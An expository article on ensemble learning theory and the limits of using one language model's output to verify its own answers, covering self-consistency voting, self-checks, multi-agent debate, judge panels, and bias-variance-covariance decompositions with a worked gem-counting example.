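# Ensemble Learning Theory and the Limits of Self-Verification by One Model

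## Four ways to check a model's answer with more model output

Ensemble learning is a branch of machine learning that combines several predictions of the same thing into one. Its theory explains when the combined prediction is more accurate than the individual ones. Errors in different directions partly cancel, but combining predictions that all err in the same way changes nothing. This theory now also applies to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model can produce several answers to the same question and comment on existing answers, so researchers and developers use model output to check model output. In self-verification, the same model produces the answer and checks it.

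There are four main ways to check a model's answer with more model output. Self-consistency draws many answers, called samples, from one model and returns the most frequent one. A self-check asks a model to judge whether an answer it gave is correct. In a debate among copies, several instances of one model read each other's answers and revise their own. A cross-model panel gives the same item (one question or claim with a true answer) to different models and combines their answers.

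Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, illustrate their method with a small arithmetic problem that can also illustrate the other three. A treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. How many gems does it hold? There are 175 − 35 = 140 rubies and 2 × 140 = 280 emeralds, so the total is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. A 2026 model would rarely get this problem wrong, but wrong answers to it are easy to follow.

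### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It then adds that token to the text and repeats. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore diverge at any token, and each then continues from its own text.

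The temperature, T, controls how widely the draws spread. A token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). If there are only two candidate tokens and their scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring one is drawn about 88% of the time at T = 1, 98% at T = 0.5, and 73% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token.

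Two solutions to the gem problem can diverge from the first line. In the example from Du and colleagues, one of two ChatGPT instances let x be the number of rubies. It then wrote the number of emeralds as 2(x − 35), wrongly subtracting the 35 from the rubies, and reached a formula that left x undetermined. So it tried values, settled on 40 rubies, and answered 225. The other instance, given the same prompt, immediately subtracted 35 from 175 and answered 595.

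Sampling noise is the part of the error that varies in this way between samples of one model on one item. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) offers a measure of the variation in answers behind this noise. The paper treats repeated answers to a yes-or-no item as independent draws, each with the same probability p of a yes. The measure is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is the chance that a new sample differs from the model's more probable answer. It does not depend on which answer is correct, so a model that answers yes 95 times in 100 scores 5% whether the right answer is yes or no.

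### The four procedures

Self-consistency prompts the model to write out its reasoning before the final answer. One then draws many samples at a temperature above zero, discards the reasoning and picks the most common final answer. If five samples of the gem problem end in 595, 560, 595, 225 and 595, the method returns 595. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed it as a replacement for greedy decoding, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They drew 40 samples per question, at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7, from four models with between 20 billion and 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

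They expected it to work because they hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, would agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones. There are many ways to get the gem problem wrong, and they lead to many different totals. The hypothesis is plausible for arithmetic slips, but much less plausible when one particular mistake is tempting, because then the wrong answers agree too.

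Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each answer by the probability that the model had assigned to the text leading up to it. On PaLM-540B, the largest of their models, the best weighting scheme did about as well as a plain count of the answers. The model had assigned nearly equal probabilities to good and bad generations, so the weights did little to distinguish them. Counting works only when two samples can give recognisably the same answer, as they can with numbers or multiple-choice letters. Applying it to essays would first require a way to decide when two essays agree.

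In a self-check, the model judges an earlier answer instead of producing another. It is given the problem and its proposed answer, and replies yes or no when asked whether the answer is correct. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces what language models know back to their training data, uses a current version of this prompt that also includes the reasoning behind the answer. The study measures accuracy as the share of cases in which the model accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. This figure does not show whether the model more often accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones. A model that accepts everything would score very well on easy questions, where most answers are right.

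The self-check also dates back to 2022, when *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* described sampling an answer from a model and then asking the same model whether this "proposed answer" was true. The score was the probability the model gave to "True". In one variant, the model also saw five of its other samples before judging. The paper warns that a model's own samples may be harder for it to classify than answers written by people, because they may lie close to the model's own line between valid and invalid answers, or because the model may be overconfident about its own output.

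Debate among copies begins like self-consistency, with several instances answering separately. Each instance then receives the others' full responses and a request to update its own, and this exchange can repeat for any number of rounds. In the gem example, the instance that had answered 225 read the other's solution and adopted its figure of 140 rubies, but made a new mistake by computing the emeralds as 2 × 140 − 35 = 245, and gave 560. The other instance stayed at 595. After one more exchange, both gave 595.

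Du and colleagues introduced this form of debate in 2023, mostly with three instances of a ChatGPT model and two rounds. The instances may not converge, so the designer needs a rule for ending the debate. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found three common rules: a majority vote, a ruling by a separate judge model, or consensus, meaning that no participant still disagrees. Almost all the systems in the review also stop after a fixed number of rounds. Some of the systems mix models from different developers, which makes the debate more like a panel whose members can read each other's answers.

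A cross-model panel can work in two ways. Its members can each solve the gem problem, after which one counts how many gave each total, or they can each judge a total that another model produced. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early example of the judging version, though it credits a 2023 method by Li and colleagues with using several judges first. Its panel consisted of three small models from different developers, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Each scored an answer without seeing the other scores. The final result was the majority verdict for right-or-wrong judgments and the average for scores from 1 to 5.

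That work is limited evidence about checking answers, because the judges in its question-answering experiments had a human-written reference answer and had to decide whether the model's answer matched it. Seeing that "560" doesn't match "595" is much easier than noticing, without a reference, that 560 is wrong.

Commercial products also use extra model output. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 in a setting that uses parallel computation while answering. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, describes Council, a feature of the company's research assistant. Council has one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model each write a complete report on the same request. A third model, acting as judge, then summarises where the two reports agree and where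 they diverge. Microsoft offers Council through Frontier, its early-access programme.

### Choosing an answer and trusting one

Council leaves the last step to its user, who may pick one of the reports or may conclude from the disagreements that neither is safe to rely on. Picking a report always gives an answer, but deciding whether to trust the reports can end in rejecting both, and someone then has to look the matter up, ask a person or run a test.

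The same tally can be used to choose an answer and to decide whether to accept it, and it can do well at one while failing at the other. Suppose five samples of the gem problem give 595, 595, 560, 225 and 385. The vote picks 595, which is correct, but only 40% of the samples agree, so a rule requiring 60% agreement would reject it. If all five samples gave 385, the same rule would accept that wrong answer.

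A self-check mainly helps decide whether to trust an answer, since a bare "incorrect" supplies no replacement. It can also help choose an answer if the model criticises its first attempt and writes a new one, or if it generates several answers and keeps one that passes. A panel of judges can serve either purpose. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies a strict rule for trust, which accepts a piece of database code only if every judge on the panel approves it. Adding a judge under this rule can never lead to more acceptances, so the panel accepts no more wrong code than before and rejects at least as much good code. The extra judge improves protection only if it rejects wrong code that all the others approve.

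To find out, one needs an answer key, a record of the correct answers. *Vibe Coding on Trial* gets its labels by running the code, which is an external check, a test whose result does not depend on any model's opinion. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses a key based on human opinion. Its items ask, for instance, whether one sentence follows from another, and the correct label is whichever one most of 100 annotators chose. People disagree about many of these items, so an "error" means a departure from the majority view. With that reservation, Kohli's data show why trusting needs a separate measurement. On one dataset, when nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed unanimously, they were wrong about one time in eleven.

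### Which errors can cancel

Suppose a model reads the last clause of the gem problem backwards and counts half as many emeralds as rubies, 70 instead of 280, for a total of 385. It also makes occasional errors in the final addition, so five samples come out as 385, 395, 385, 375 and 385. The addition errors of +10 and −10 are sampling noise, and they cancel in the average. The misreading makes every sample 210 too low before any addition error. This is a shared error, the part of the error on an item that all the combined answers have in common. The average and the vote are both 385, and five hundred more samples of the same kind would not change either.

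In symbols, let t be the true answer, s the shared error and eᵢ whatever is peculiar to sample i. Each answer is then

aᵢ = t + s + eᵢ

and the average of m answers is

t + s + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₘ)/m.

If the eᵢ scatter independently around zero, the last term shrinks as m grows. The shared error s does not depend on m. Answers chosen from a list of options have no meaningful average, so a vote replaces the average. As samples accumulate, the vote settles on the model's most common answer to the item, whether or not that answer is right.

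Whether an error is shared depends on which answers one combines. All samples from one model share the misreading above. If five different models answer the same item and only one misreads the clause, 595 gets four votes and 385 gets one. But if the wording misleads all five, they unanimously return 385. Without an answer key, nobody could tell whether a unanimous 385 or a unanimous 595 was correct.

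In debate and the self-check, later outputs respond to earlier ones, so they are no longer independent draws. An instance may drop its own mistake after reading a correct solution, as happened in the gem example, but it could also adopt another instance's mistake. In a self-check, the misreading that produced 385 may well lead the model to approve 385 too.

For a given item, combining a set of answers or verdicts can cancel the part of their error that differs from one to the next, but the part they all share remains however many are added. The question for each method is therefore which errors are of which kind. In ensemble theory, the expected error of an average splits exactly into bias, variance and covariance.

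## How the error of an average splits into bias, variance and covariance

Both decompositions in this section apply to the average of several numerical estimates of the same quantity. The error of the average is measured by squaring its difference from the true value, so an average of 14 has a squared error of 16 if the true value is 10. The theory grew out of research in the 1990s on small neural networks, whose outputs for the same input differed because each network had started from different random weights or learned from different data. The algebra does not depend on where the estimates come from, so it also applies when a language model estimates the population of a town ten times.

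### Disagreement among estimates already in hand

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, compared the error of an average with the errors of the estimates behind it. Let a₁, a₂, …, a_M be M estimates, ā their average and t the true value. The error of any one estimate is its distance from the average plus the average's distance from the truth:

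aᵢ − t = (aᵢ − ā) + (ā − t)

Squaring both sides gives

(aᵢ − t)² = (aᵢ − ā)² + (ā − t)² + 2(aᵢ − ā)(ā − t)

Now average this over all M estimates. Deviations from an average sum to zero, and ā − t is the same for every estimate, so the last term disappears. Rearranging what remains gives the ambiguity decomposition:

(ā − t)² = mean of (aᵢ − t)² − mean of (aᵢ − ā)²

The squared error of the average equals the average squared error minus the spread of the estimates around their average. Krogh and Vedelsby called that spread the ambiguity. They left out most of the algebra. The short proof above follows *Diversity Creation Methods* (Brown, Wyatt and colleagues, 2004).

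Suppose three estimates are 12, 14 and 16, so their average is 14, and the truth is 10. The squared errors are 4, 16 and 36, with a mean of 18.67. The squared distances from the average are 4, 0 and 4, with a mean of 2.67. The average's squared error is therefore 18.67 − 2.67 = 16, which is the square of its distance of 4 from the truth. If the truth is 14 instead, the squared errors are 4, 0 and 4, and the average's squared error is 2.67 − 2.67 = 0. The estimates disagree by the same amount in both cases, even though the average is off by 4 in the first and exactly right in the second.

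Since the spread cannot be negative, the average never has a larger squared error than its members have on average. It can easily do worse than the best member. When the truth is 10, the estimate of 12 has a squared error of 4, compared with 16 for the average. But someone who cannot tell which member is best could only pick one at random, and the average has a smaller expected squared error than a random pick unless all the estimates are identical. If they are identical, the spread is zero and averaging gains nothing, even with a million networks, as Krogh and Vedelsby remarked.

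The spread is also useful because one can calculate it without knowing the true value. The left side of the decomposition is a square, so it cannot be negative, and the members' average squared error must therefore be at least as large as their spread. Estimates of 12, 14 and 16, for example, must have an average squared error of at least 2.67, whatever the true value is. The spread does not set an upper limit on the error, since the true value could be 1,000.

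Krogh and Vedelsby used the lower limit to choose training examples. When networks disagree strongly on an input, their average error there must be large, so that input is a good one to get the true value for. They trained five networks on a simple function, starting from a single example. At each step they compared 800 random inputs and added the one on which the networks disagreed most. The ensemble had clearly lower error than one trained on randomly chosen examples. They warned that a small disagreement does not guarantee a small error.

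The identity also holds for a weighted average if the weights are non-negative and sum to one. The best weight for a member can be zero if the member is too inaccurate or too similar to the rest.

### The expected error of an average

Choosing how many samples to draw requires knowing the expected error beforehand. E[ ] denotes an average over all possible draws. Here, the item and the model (or models) stay fixed, and only the random choice of tokens varies. In the neural-network literature, the training data and starting weights usually vary too.

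Three quantities describe the estimates:

- The bias of estimator i is its average error, bᵢ = E[aᵢ] − t.
- Its variance is its spread around its own mean, vᵢ = E[(aᵢ − E[aᵢ])²].
- The covariance of estimators i and j is cᵢⱼ = E[(aᵢ − E[aᵢ])(aⱼ − E[aⱼ])]. It is positive when the two tend to land above their own means together and below them together, and zero when they vary independently.

For a single estimator, splitting the error at the estimator's mean and squaring, as before, gives an expected squared error of b² + v. An average of M estimates is itself an estimator, so its expected squared error is also its squared bias plus its variance. Its bias is the mean of the individual biases, b̄. To find its variance, square the sum of the M deviations and divide by M². The square contains M variances and M(M − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of different estimators. With v̄ for the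 average variance and c̄ for the average covariance, the variance of the average is

(M v̄ + M(M − 1) c̄)/M² = v̄/M + (1 − 1/M) c̄

and the whole decomposition is

E[(ā − t)²] = b̄² + v̄/M + (1 − 1/M) c̄

Ueda and Nakano (1996), in *Generalization error of ensemble estimators*, derived the bias-variance-covariance decomposition for machine learning, with a further term for noise in the values to be predicted. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, point to an equivalent formula in Harry Markowitz's 1952 work on investment portfolios, where holding many shares reduces risk much less if they all rise and fall together.

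If the added estimates resemble the earlier ones, the squared mean bias stays the same as M grows, while the variance term halves each time M doubles and approaches zero. The covariance has a weight of 0 for one estimate, 0.5 for two, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred, so it matters more as the variance term shrinks. *Bias, Variance and the Combination of Least Squares Estimators* describes the same pattern for weighted combinations. With very many estimates, the expected squared error approaches b̄² + c̄.

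Negative covariance would reduce the error of the average, because one estimator would tend to be high when another was low. But in a large ensemble the average covariance can be only slightly negative. The variance of the average cannot fall below zero, so c̄ cannot be lower than −v̄/(M − 1). With two estimators this limit is −v̄, at which their deviations cancel completely, and with a hundred it is about −v̄/100.

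### One model sampled often, or several models sampled once

Suppose each estimate has a variance of 9 and the covariances are all 0. Repeated samples from one fixed model on one item have zero covariance because each run draws its tokens independently.

If the model has a bias of 2 on this item, one sample has an expected squared error of 2² + 9 = 13. Averaging nine samples lowers this to 4 + 9/9 = 5, but no number of samples can lower it below 4, the squared bias. When all the samples come from one model, its bias on an item is the shared error s from the gem problem.

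Now take three different models, again with a variance of 9 each, and draw one sample from each. If their biases are 2, 1 and −3, the mean bias is 0 and the expected squared error is 0 + 9/3 = 3. If their biases are 2, 1 and 3, the mean bias is 2 and the expected squared error is 4 + 3 = 7, the same as for three samples from the single model with bias 2.

The two panels differ only in the direction of the third model's bias, and each model is equally accurate in both, since a bias of −3 adds as much to squared error as a bias of 3. Using different models therefore lowers the bias term only to the extent that their biases point in different directions. In the second panel, it would be better to use only the model with bias 1, because many samples from it would bring the expected squared error down towards 1, whereas many samples from all three would leave it at 4. However, choosing which model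 to keep requires knowing the biases.

Cancellation can make even an inaccurate member useful. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the true value is 4, the average of five networks is 3, and one of them predicts 8. Correcting that network's prediction to 4 would lower the average to 2.2, further from the truth, because its large error had been offsetting the errors of the other four.

### The effective number of votes

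Correlation expresses covariance on a scale from −1 to 1. If all the estimates have the same variance v, and every pair has the same correlation ρ, then each covariance is ρv. The variance of the average becomes

v/M + (1 − 1/M)ρv = v(1 + (M − 1)ρ)/M

Independent estimates would have given v divided by their number. The effective number of votes is therefore the number of independent estimates whose average would vary as much:

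effective number = M/(1 + (M − 1)ρ)

The effective number is M when ρ = 0. When ρ = 1, it is 1 for any M. When ρ is between 0 and 1, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by M shows that the effective number rises towards 1/ρ as M grows but never exceeds it.

| Correlation ρ | 3 estimates | 9 estimates | 100 estimates | Ceiling 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 9.2 | 10 |
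| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The idea is much older than language models. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and found the upper limits on their precision "remarkably low". *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula for votes, counting a right one as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If each vote is right with probability p, its variance is p(1 − p), and the rest of the derivation is unchanged. *RoPoLL* (2026), which studies panels of models acting as judges, assumes correlations between 0.3 and 0.5 and uses the ceiling to argue for panels of only three. The "two effective votes" in the title of Kohli's paper come from putting a correlation of 0.39, measured over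 items, into this formula.

The number of effective votes is easy to misread, mainly because it leaves out bias. It compares the variances of two averages, both of which could be far from the truth. Nine hundred separate samples from the model with bias 2 count as nine hundred effective votes within an item, but their average still misses the truth by about 2.

The formula also assumes equal variances, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out. Suppose two unbiased estimators have variances of 1 and 9 and a correlation of 0.5. Their covariance is 0.5 × 1 × 3 = 1.5, and their average has a variance of (1 + 9 + 2 × 1.5)/4 = 3.25. The formula gives the pair 1.33 effective votes, even though their average has 3.25 times the variance of the first estimator alone.

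The correlation also depends on which data it is calculated from. A model that judges whether responses are correct might accept 95% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones, with each new verdict on the same response drawn independently. Its verdicts on any one response are then uncorrelated. But if a single correlation is calculated over an equal mixture of right and wrong responses, two verdicts on the same response have a correlation of 0.81, because the model usually accepts right responses and rejects wrong ones. The ceiling would then be about 1.2 votes, and repeated verdicts from a good checker would look almost completely redundant.

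*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) avoids this by calculating the effective number separately for right and wrong responses. When its data were pooled, the verdicts of two models that reason by default appeared much more strongly correlated than those of the other models. The difference disappeared when right and wrong responses were separated.

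Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, apply the decomposition to numerical estimates by language models. Putting ρv in place of the covariance, they write the expected squared error of M estimates as

b² + ρv + (1 − ρ)v/M

Only the last term shrinks. The paper calls ρv the correlation floor. One of its tasks was to estimate what share of a group, such as women, would find an online comment toxic. The answer key for each of the 120 comments was the average judgment of at least 50 members of the group.

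Averaging more people's estimates reduced error quickly at first, then the gains levelled off, which is consistent with a correlation floor on top of the bias. Averaging several samples from one GPT model brought only modest gains, which Amin and colleagues attribute to the samples' small variance. If a model gives nearly the same number each time, v is close to zero and averaging can remove very little error, whatever ρ is. A flat curve is therefore not enough to show that errors are correlated.

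A single model estimate was still about as accurate as the average of three to five direct ratings by members of the group. An estimator with low variance and moderate bias can be more accurate than the average of a few unbiased estimates that vary widely. As more human ratings are averaged, their variance term falls towards zero while the model's bias remains, so the human average should eventually become more accurate.

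### Why not simply maximise disagreement

Making the estimates disagree more does not always make their average more accurate. The ambiguity decomposition subtracts the spread from the average squared error of the individual estimates, and a change that increases the spread can increase that error even more. Suppose someone samples the model with bias 2 nine times, at a higher temperature that raises its variance from 9 to 36 and leaves its bias unchanged. The expected spread around the average rises from 8 to 32, while the average squared error of a single sample rises from 13 to 40. The average squared error of the combined answer therefore rises from 13 − 8 = 5 to 40 − 32 = 8.

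Brown and colleagues traced this to a quantity that adds the same amount to the average individual error and to the disagreement. The quantity is the average variance plus the spread of the estimators' means around the mean of the average. Subtracting the disagreement from the error cancels it. Part of any increase in disagreement is therefore just an increase in individual error.

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, turned this relationship into a general theory. Their decomposition for squared error follows from the two steps already taken. First, take the expected value of both sides of the ambiguity decomposition. Then split each member's expected squared error into its squared bias and its variance. Leaving aside noise in the true answers, the result is

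expected squared error = average squared bias + average variance − diversity

where diversity is the expected spread of the estimates around their average. The difference from Ueda and Nakano's version lies in where the cancellation of opposite biases appears. Ueda and Nakano average the biases before squaring, so the cancellation reduces the bias term. Wood and colleagues square them first, and the cancellation then counts as diversity. The table applies their version to three groups of three estimates from the earlier examples.

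| Three estimates from | Average squared bias | Average variance | Diversity | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, bias 2 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Three models, biases 2, 1, 3 | 4.67 | 9 | 6.67 | 7 |
| Three models, biases 2, 1, −3 | 4.67 | 9 | 10.67 | 3 |

Samples from one model all have the same bias, so their diversity can never exceed their average variance. In the first row, diversity would approach 9 with more samples, leaving an error of 4. Only estimators with different biases can exceed that limit, as in the last row. The middle row has more diversity than the first, but its error is no lower because its members are slightly worse on average.

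The same structure holds for other measures of error, provided that the combining rule suits the measure. Cross-entropy scores a forecast by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. For this loss, Wood and colleagues combine forecasts by a normalised geometric mean. They multiply the probabilities for each outcome, take the M-th root, and rescale the results to sum to one. Forecasts of 0.7 and 0.97 for an event combine to about 0.897. If the event happens, the two forecasts have an average loss of 0.1936 and the combined forecast has a loss of 0.1090. If it does not happen, these losses are 2.3553 and 2.2707. Combining reduces the loss by 0.0846 in both cases. As with the estimates of 12, 14 and 16, the gain from disagreement does not depend on the truth.

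An ordinary average of the two forecasts, 0.835, also has a lower loss than the forecasts have on average. But the gain is about 0.01 if the event happens and 0.55 if it does not, so it now depends on the outcome as well as the forecasts. Wood and colleagues prove exact decompositions for squared error, cross-entropy, the Poisson loss used for counts, and the rest of a family called Bregman divergences. Heskes (2025) proved in *Bias-variance decompositions* that no such additive split exists when answers are scored only as right or wrong.

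Wood and colleagues reject maximising diversity because more diversity lowers the expected error only if the average bias and variance stay the same. Adding members of the same kind meets that condition. In their experiments, each decision tree learned from a random resample of the same housing data. Average bias and variance stayed constant as the ensemble grew, and all the improvement came from diversity. With 30 trees of unlimited depth, the squared error was 0.30, of which about 0.28 was average bias. Diversity had cancelled nearly all the variance, so adding similar trees could have reduced the error very little.

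Changing the members of an ensemble can alter their bias and variance as well as their diversity. On images of handwritten digits, ensembles of small neural networks were more diverse than ensembles of networks five times as large, but the larger networks did better because their bias and variance were so much lower. Random forests, which add further randomness to each decision tree, did worse than ordinary resampled trees in small ensembles and better in large ones. Their individual trees varied more, and the added diversity made up for this only when there were enough trees.

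To encourage disagreement while preserving accuracy, Brown and colleagues trained networks together, rewarding each for being accurate and for differing from the ensemble's average, with an adjustable weight on the second reward. In predicting a chemical property of molecules, 12 networks trained this way had a squared error of 0.59, compared with 0.77 for 12 trained separately. On a second dataset, standard ensemble methods did better than this one. The best weight for the chemical data was 0.5. In other tests, the networks' parameters diverged when the researchers set the weight too high.

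## Why one mistake can count as bias or as covariance, and a test on numerical estimates

Bias, variance and covariance are averages over random draws, so their values depend on what changes from one draw to the next. When one model answers one item repeatedly, only its choice of tokens changes. When a researcher tests the model on five hundred questions, the item changes too. Much of ensemble theory, including the work of Ueda and Nakano and of Wood and colleagues, averages over possible sets of training data instead. A mistake that a model repeats on an item is bias if only the tokens change, but it can count as covariance if the items or the training data change.

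### One mistake under three averages

The earlier model had a variance of 9 and a bias of 2 on one item. Averaging nine samples reduced only the variance, leaving an expected squared error of 5. If the model's bias on a second item is −2, the expected squared error there is also 5.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) checked this pattern on OpenAI's o4-mini. They collected 320 answers to each question in GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Each answer gave a probability for every option. When they averaged the probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and the bias did not change.

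Now pick one of the two items at random before drawing any samples. The model is as much too high on one item as it is too low on the other, so its bias over both is 0. But two samples on the same item now tend to be too high together or too low together. Let x₁ and x₂ be their errors. The law of total covariance states that

cov(x₁, x₂) = E[cov(x₁, x₂ | item)] + cov(E[x₁ | item], E[x₂ | item])

where the vertical bar means "with the item held fixed". The first term is the average covariance within an item, which is zero for samples of one model. In the second term, both expectations equal the model's bias on the chosen item, so the term is the variance of that bias over items. The bias is 2 or −2 with equal probability, which gives a variance of 4. The two samples therefore have a covariance of 4.

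The variance of a single sample also rises by 4, from 9 to 13. For nine samples, the decomposition gives 0² + 13/9 + (8/9) × 4 = 5, the same total as before. The correlation is 4/13, or about 0.31, so the nine samples are worth 2.6 effective votes across items, though they are still worth nine within each item.

Only the part of the bias that varies across items counts as covariance. If the model were 2 too high on both items, its overall bias would still be 2 and the covariance would be 0. In general, the average squared item bias equals the square of the overall bias plus the variance of the item biases.

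The third average keeps the item fixed and varies the training. Suppose a developer trains the same model many times, each time from new random starting weights. Half of the trainings produce a model with a bias of 2 on the item, and the other half produce a model with a bias of −2. The calculation is the same, with "training" in place of "item".

| What varies | Bias | Variance of one sample | Covariance of two samples | Expected squared error of nine |
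|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens only | 2 or −2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Tokens and item | 0 | 13 | 4 | 5 |
| Tokens and training; all nine samples from one training | 0 | 13 | 4 | 5 |
| Tokens and training; one sample from each of nine trainings | 0 | 13 | 0 | 1.4 |

The last row shows that the third average separates mistakes that another training run would remove from mistakes that every run repeats. If every run produced a model with a bias of 2 on the item, that would still be bias under the third average, and nine trained models would do no better than nine samples from one of them.

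The same ambiguity arises with random forests, whose trees all learn from one training set with some added randomness. The textbook chapter *Random Forests* warns against confusing two correlations. With the training set fixed, two trees' predictions for a given input have zero covariance, because each tree draws its randomness independently. Across repeated draws of the training set, the predictions of two trees grown from the same set are correlated, and this correlation limits how far averaging can reduce the forest's variance. Samples from one language model correspond to trees grown from one training set.

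The choice of what to average over can change how an error is explained. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, analysed a simple kind of network whose test error peaks when the network is just large enough to fit its training data exactly. If the starting weights are held fixed while calculating the bias, the peak appears in the bias. If the weights vary along with everything else, the bias falls steadily as the network grows, and the peak appears in the variance. When that variance is split further, one order of splitting attributes the peak to the weights and the other to the training data. Adlam and Pennington traced the peak to the interaction of the two, and averaging over either one removes it.

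### Training the same model again

Language models are expensive to train, so evidence about repeated training comes mostly from small ones. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 300 million parameters on the same 200 million tokens, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data, and averaged their predictions. The average's cross-entropy loss, extrapolated to an unlimited number of such models, was 3.34. The extrapolated loss for a single model of unlimited size trained on the same text was 3.43, and averaging three small models was enough to get below that. Some of each model's error was therefore specific to its own training run. Drawing more samples from one model would not remove this error, because the samples only reproduce that model's probabilities.

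*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) divides the avoidable loss into the part that averaging separately trained models removes and the part that remains. Both parts shrank as the models grew, but the remaining part shrank faster, so disagreement between the separately trained models made up a growing share of the avoidable loss.

That benefit depends on how much of their training the models share. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also trained small models that shared the first part of a run and then saw the remaining data in different orders. According to the curve they fitted, models that split halfway through disagree about 63% less than models trained fully separately, and models that split with a tenth of the run left disagree about 82% less. Two products adapted from one base model may therefore resemble two samples from a single model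 more than two independent models.

### In what sense samples of one model are correlated

Papers on teams of language models often state that copies of one model make correlated errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) simulated a betting market in which ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B traded on the answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They found an error correlation of 0.70 among the copies and concluded that they were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Traders could see the current price, so they might have influenced each other. But when four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answered alone, separate runs of the same model still had an average correlation of 0.68.

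Begin and colleagues calculated these correlations over 50 questions. Suppose a model's runs are independent, and each run has a 90% chance of getting any question in one half of a set wrong and a 10% chance in the other half. Two runs then have an error correlation of 0.64 over the whole set, although the correlation on any one question is zero. For independent runs, the correlation over a set of questions is the share of the variance that comes from differences between questions, and the rest of the variance is sampling noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides the uncertainty of a benchmark score in the same way, into noise from resampling the answers and noise from the choice of questions.

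The correlation can therefore fall because the model has become noisier. When Begin and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.54 and accuracy fell from 71.2% to 69.3%. At a temperature of 1.5, the correlation was 0.21, which makes ten copies equivalent to 3.4 forecasters by the formula, but accuracy fell to 61.9%.

The correlation between errors can also rise while the model improves. The paper's main claim is that preference optimisation, a training stage that steers a model towards preferred answers, makes errors more correlated. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, it raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75 and the accuracy of individual answers from 67.9% to 78.1%. The tuned model was more consistent from run to run, which made voting less useful.

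The practical conclusion about extra copies still stands. Going from 5 to 40 traders left the market's accuracy between 66% and 70%, no better than one copy working alone. But calling the copies' mistakes "correlated" makes it unclear how to fix them. Keeping the copies apart would help if they had influenced each other, but separate runs of one model are already independent on each question and still repeat its mistakes.

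Other papers use the word in other senses. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) uses it for the similarity of the agents' outputs, which the paper calls a coarse measure. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) converts the probability that two agents give the same answer after communicating into an effective team size. Communication can make agents' answers to a single item depend on each other. But the measure does not distinguish agreement on a wrong answer from agreement on a right one, so a team whose members always answer correctly has an effective size of one.

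### Three parts of an estimation error

Numerical estimates allow a more direct test, because a high estimate can offset a low one and the size of each error is known. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) used Fermi questions, which ask for quantities one can only estimate, such as how much coffee conference participants drank.

In this test, an estimate's error is its base-10 logarithm minus that of the true value, which gives the error in orders of magnitude. An estimate ten times too high has an error of +1, and one a hundred times too low has an error of −2. A team's answer is the geometric mean of its members' estimates, which is the ordinary mean on this logarithmic scale.

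Each error has three parts:

error = μ + d + u

The first, μ, is the model's overall bias, its average error over all items. The item-level error d is how much the model's average error on this item differs from μ. The residual u changes from sample to sample and averages to zero on each item. All the model's samples on an item share μ and d, so μ + d is the shared error.

Let A be the variance of d over items and B the average variance of u within an item. The mean of N independent samples then has an expected squared error over items of

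μ² + A + B/N

Only the last term depends on N. The ratio A/(A + B) is both the item-level share of the variance and the correlation between two samples across items.

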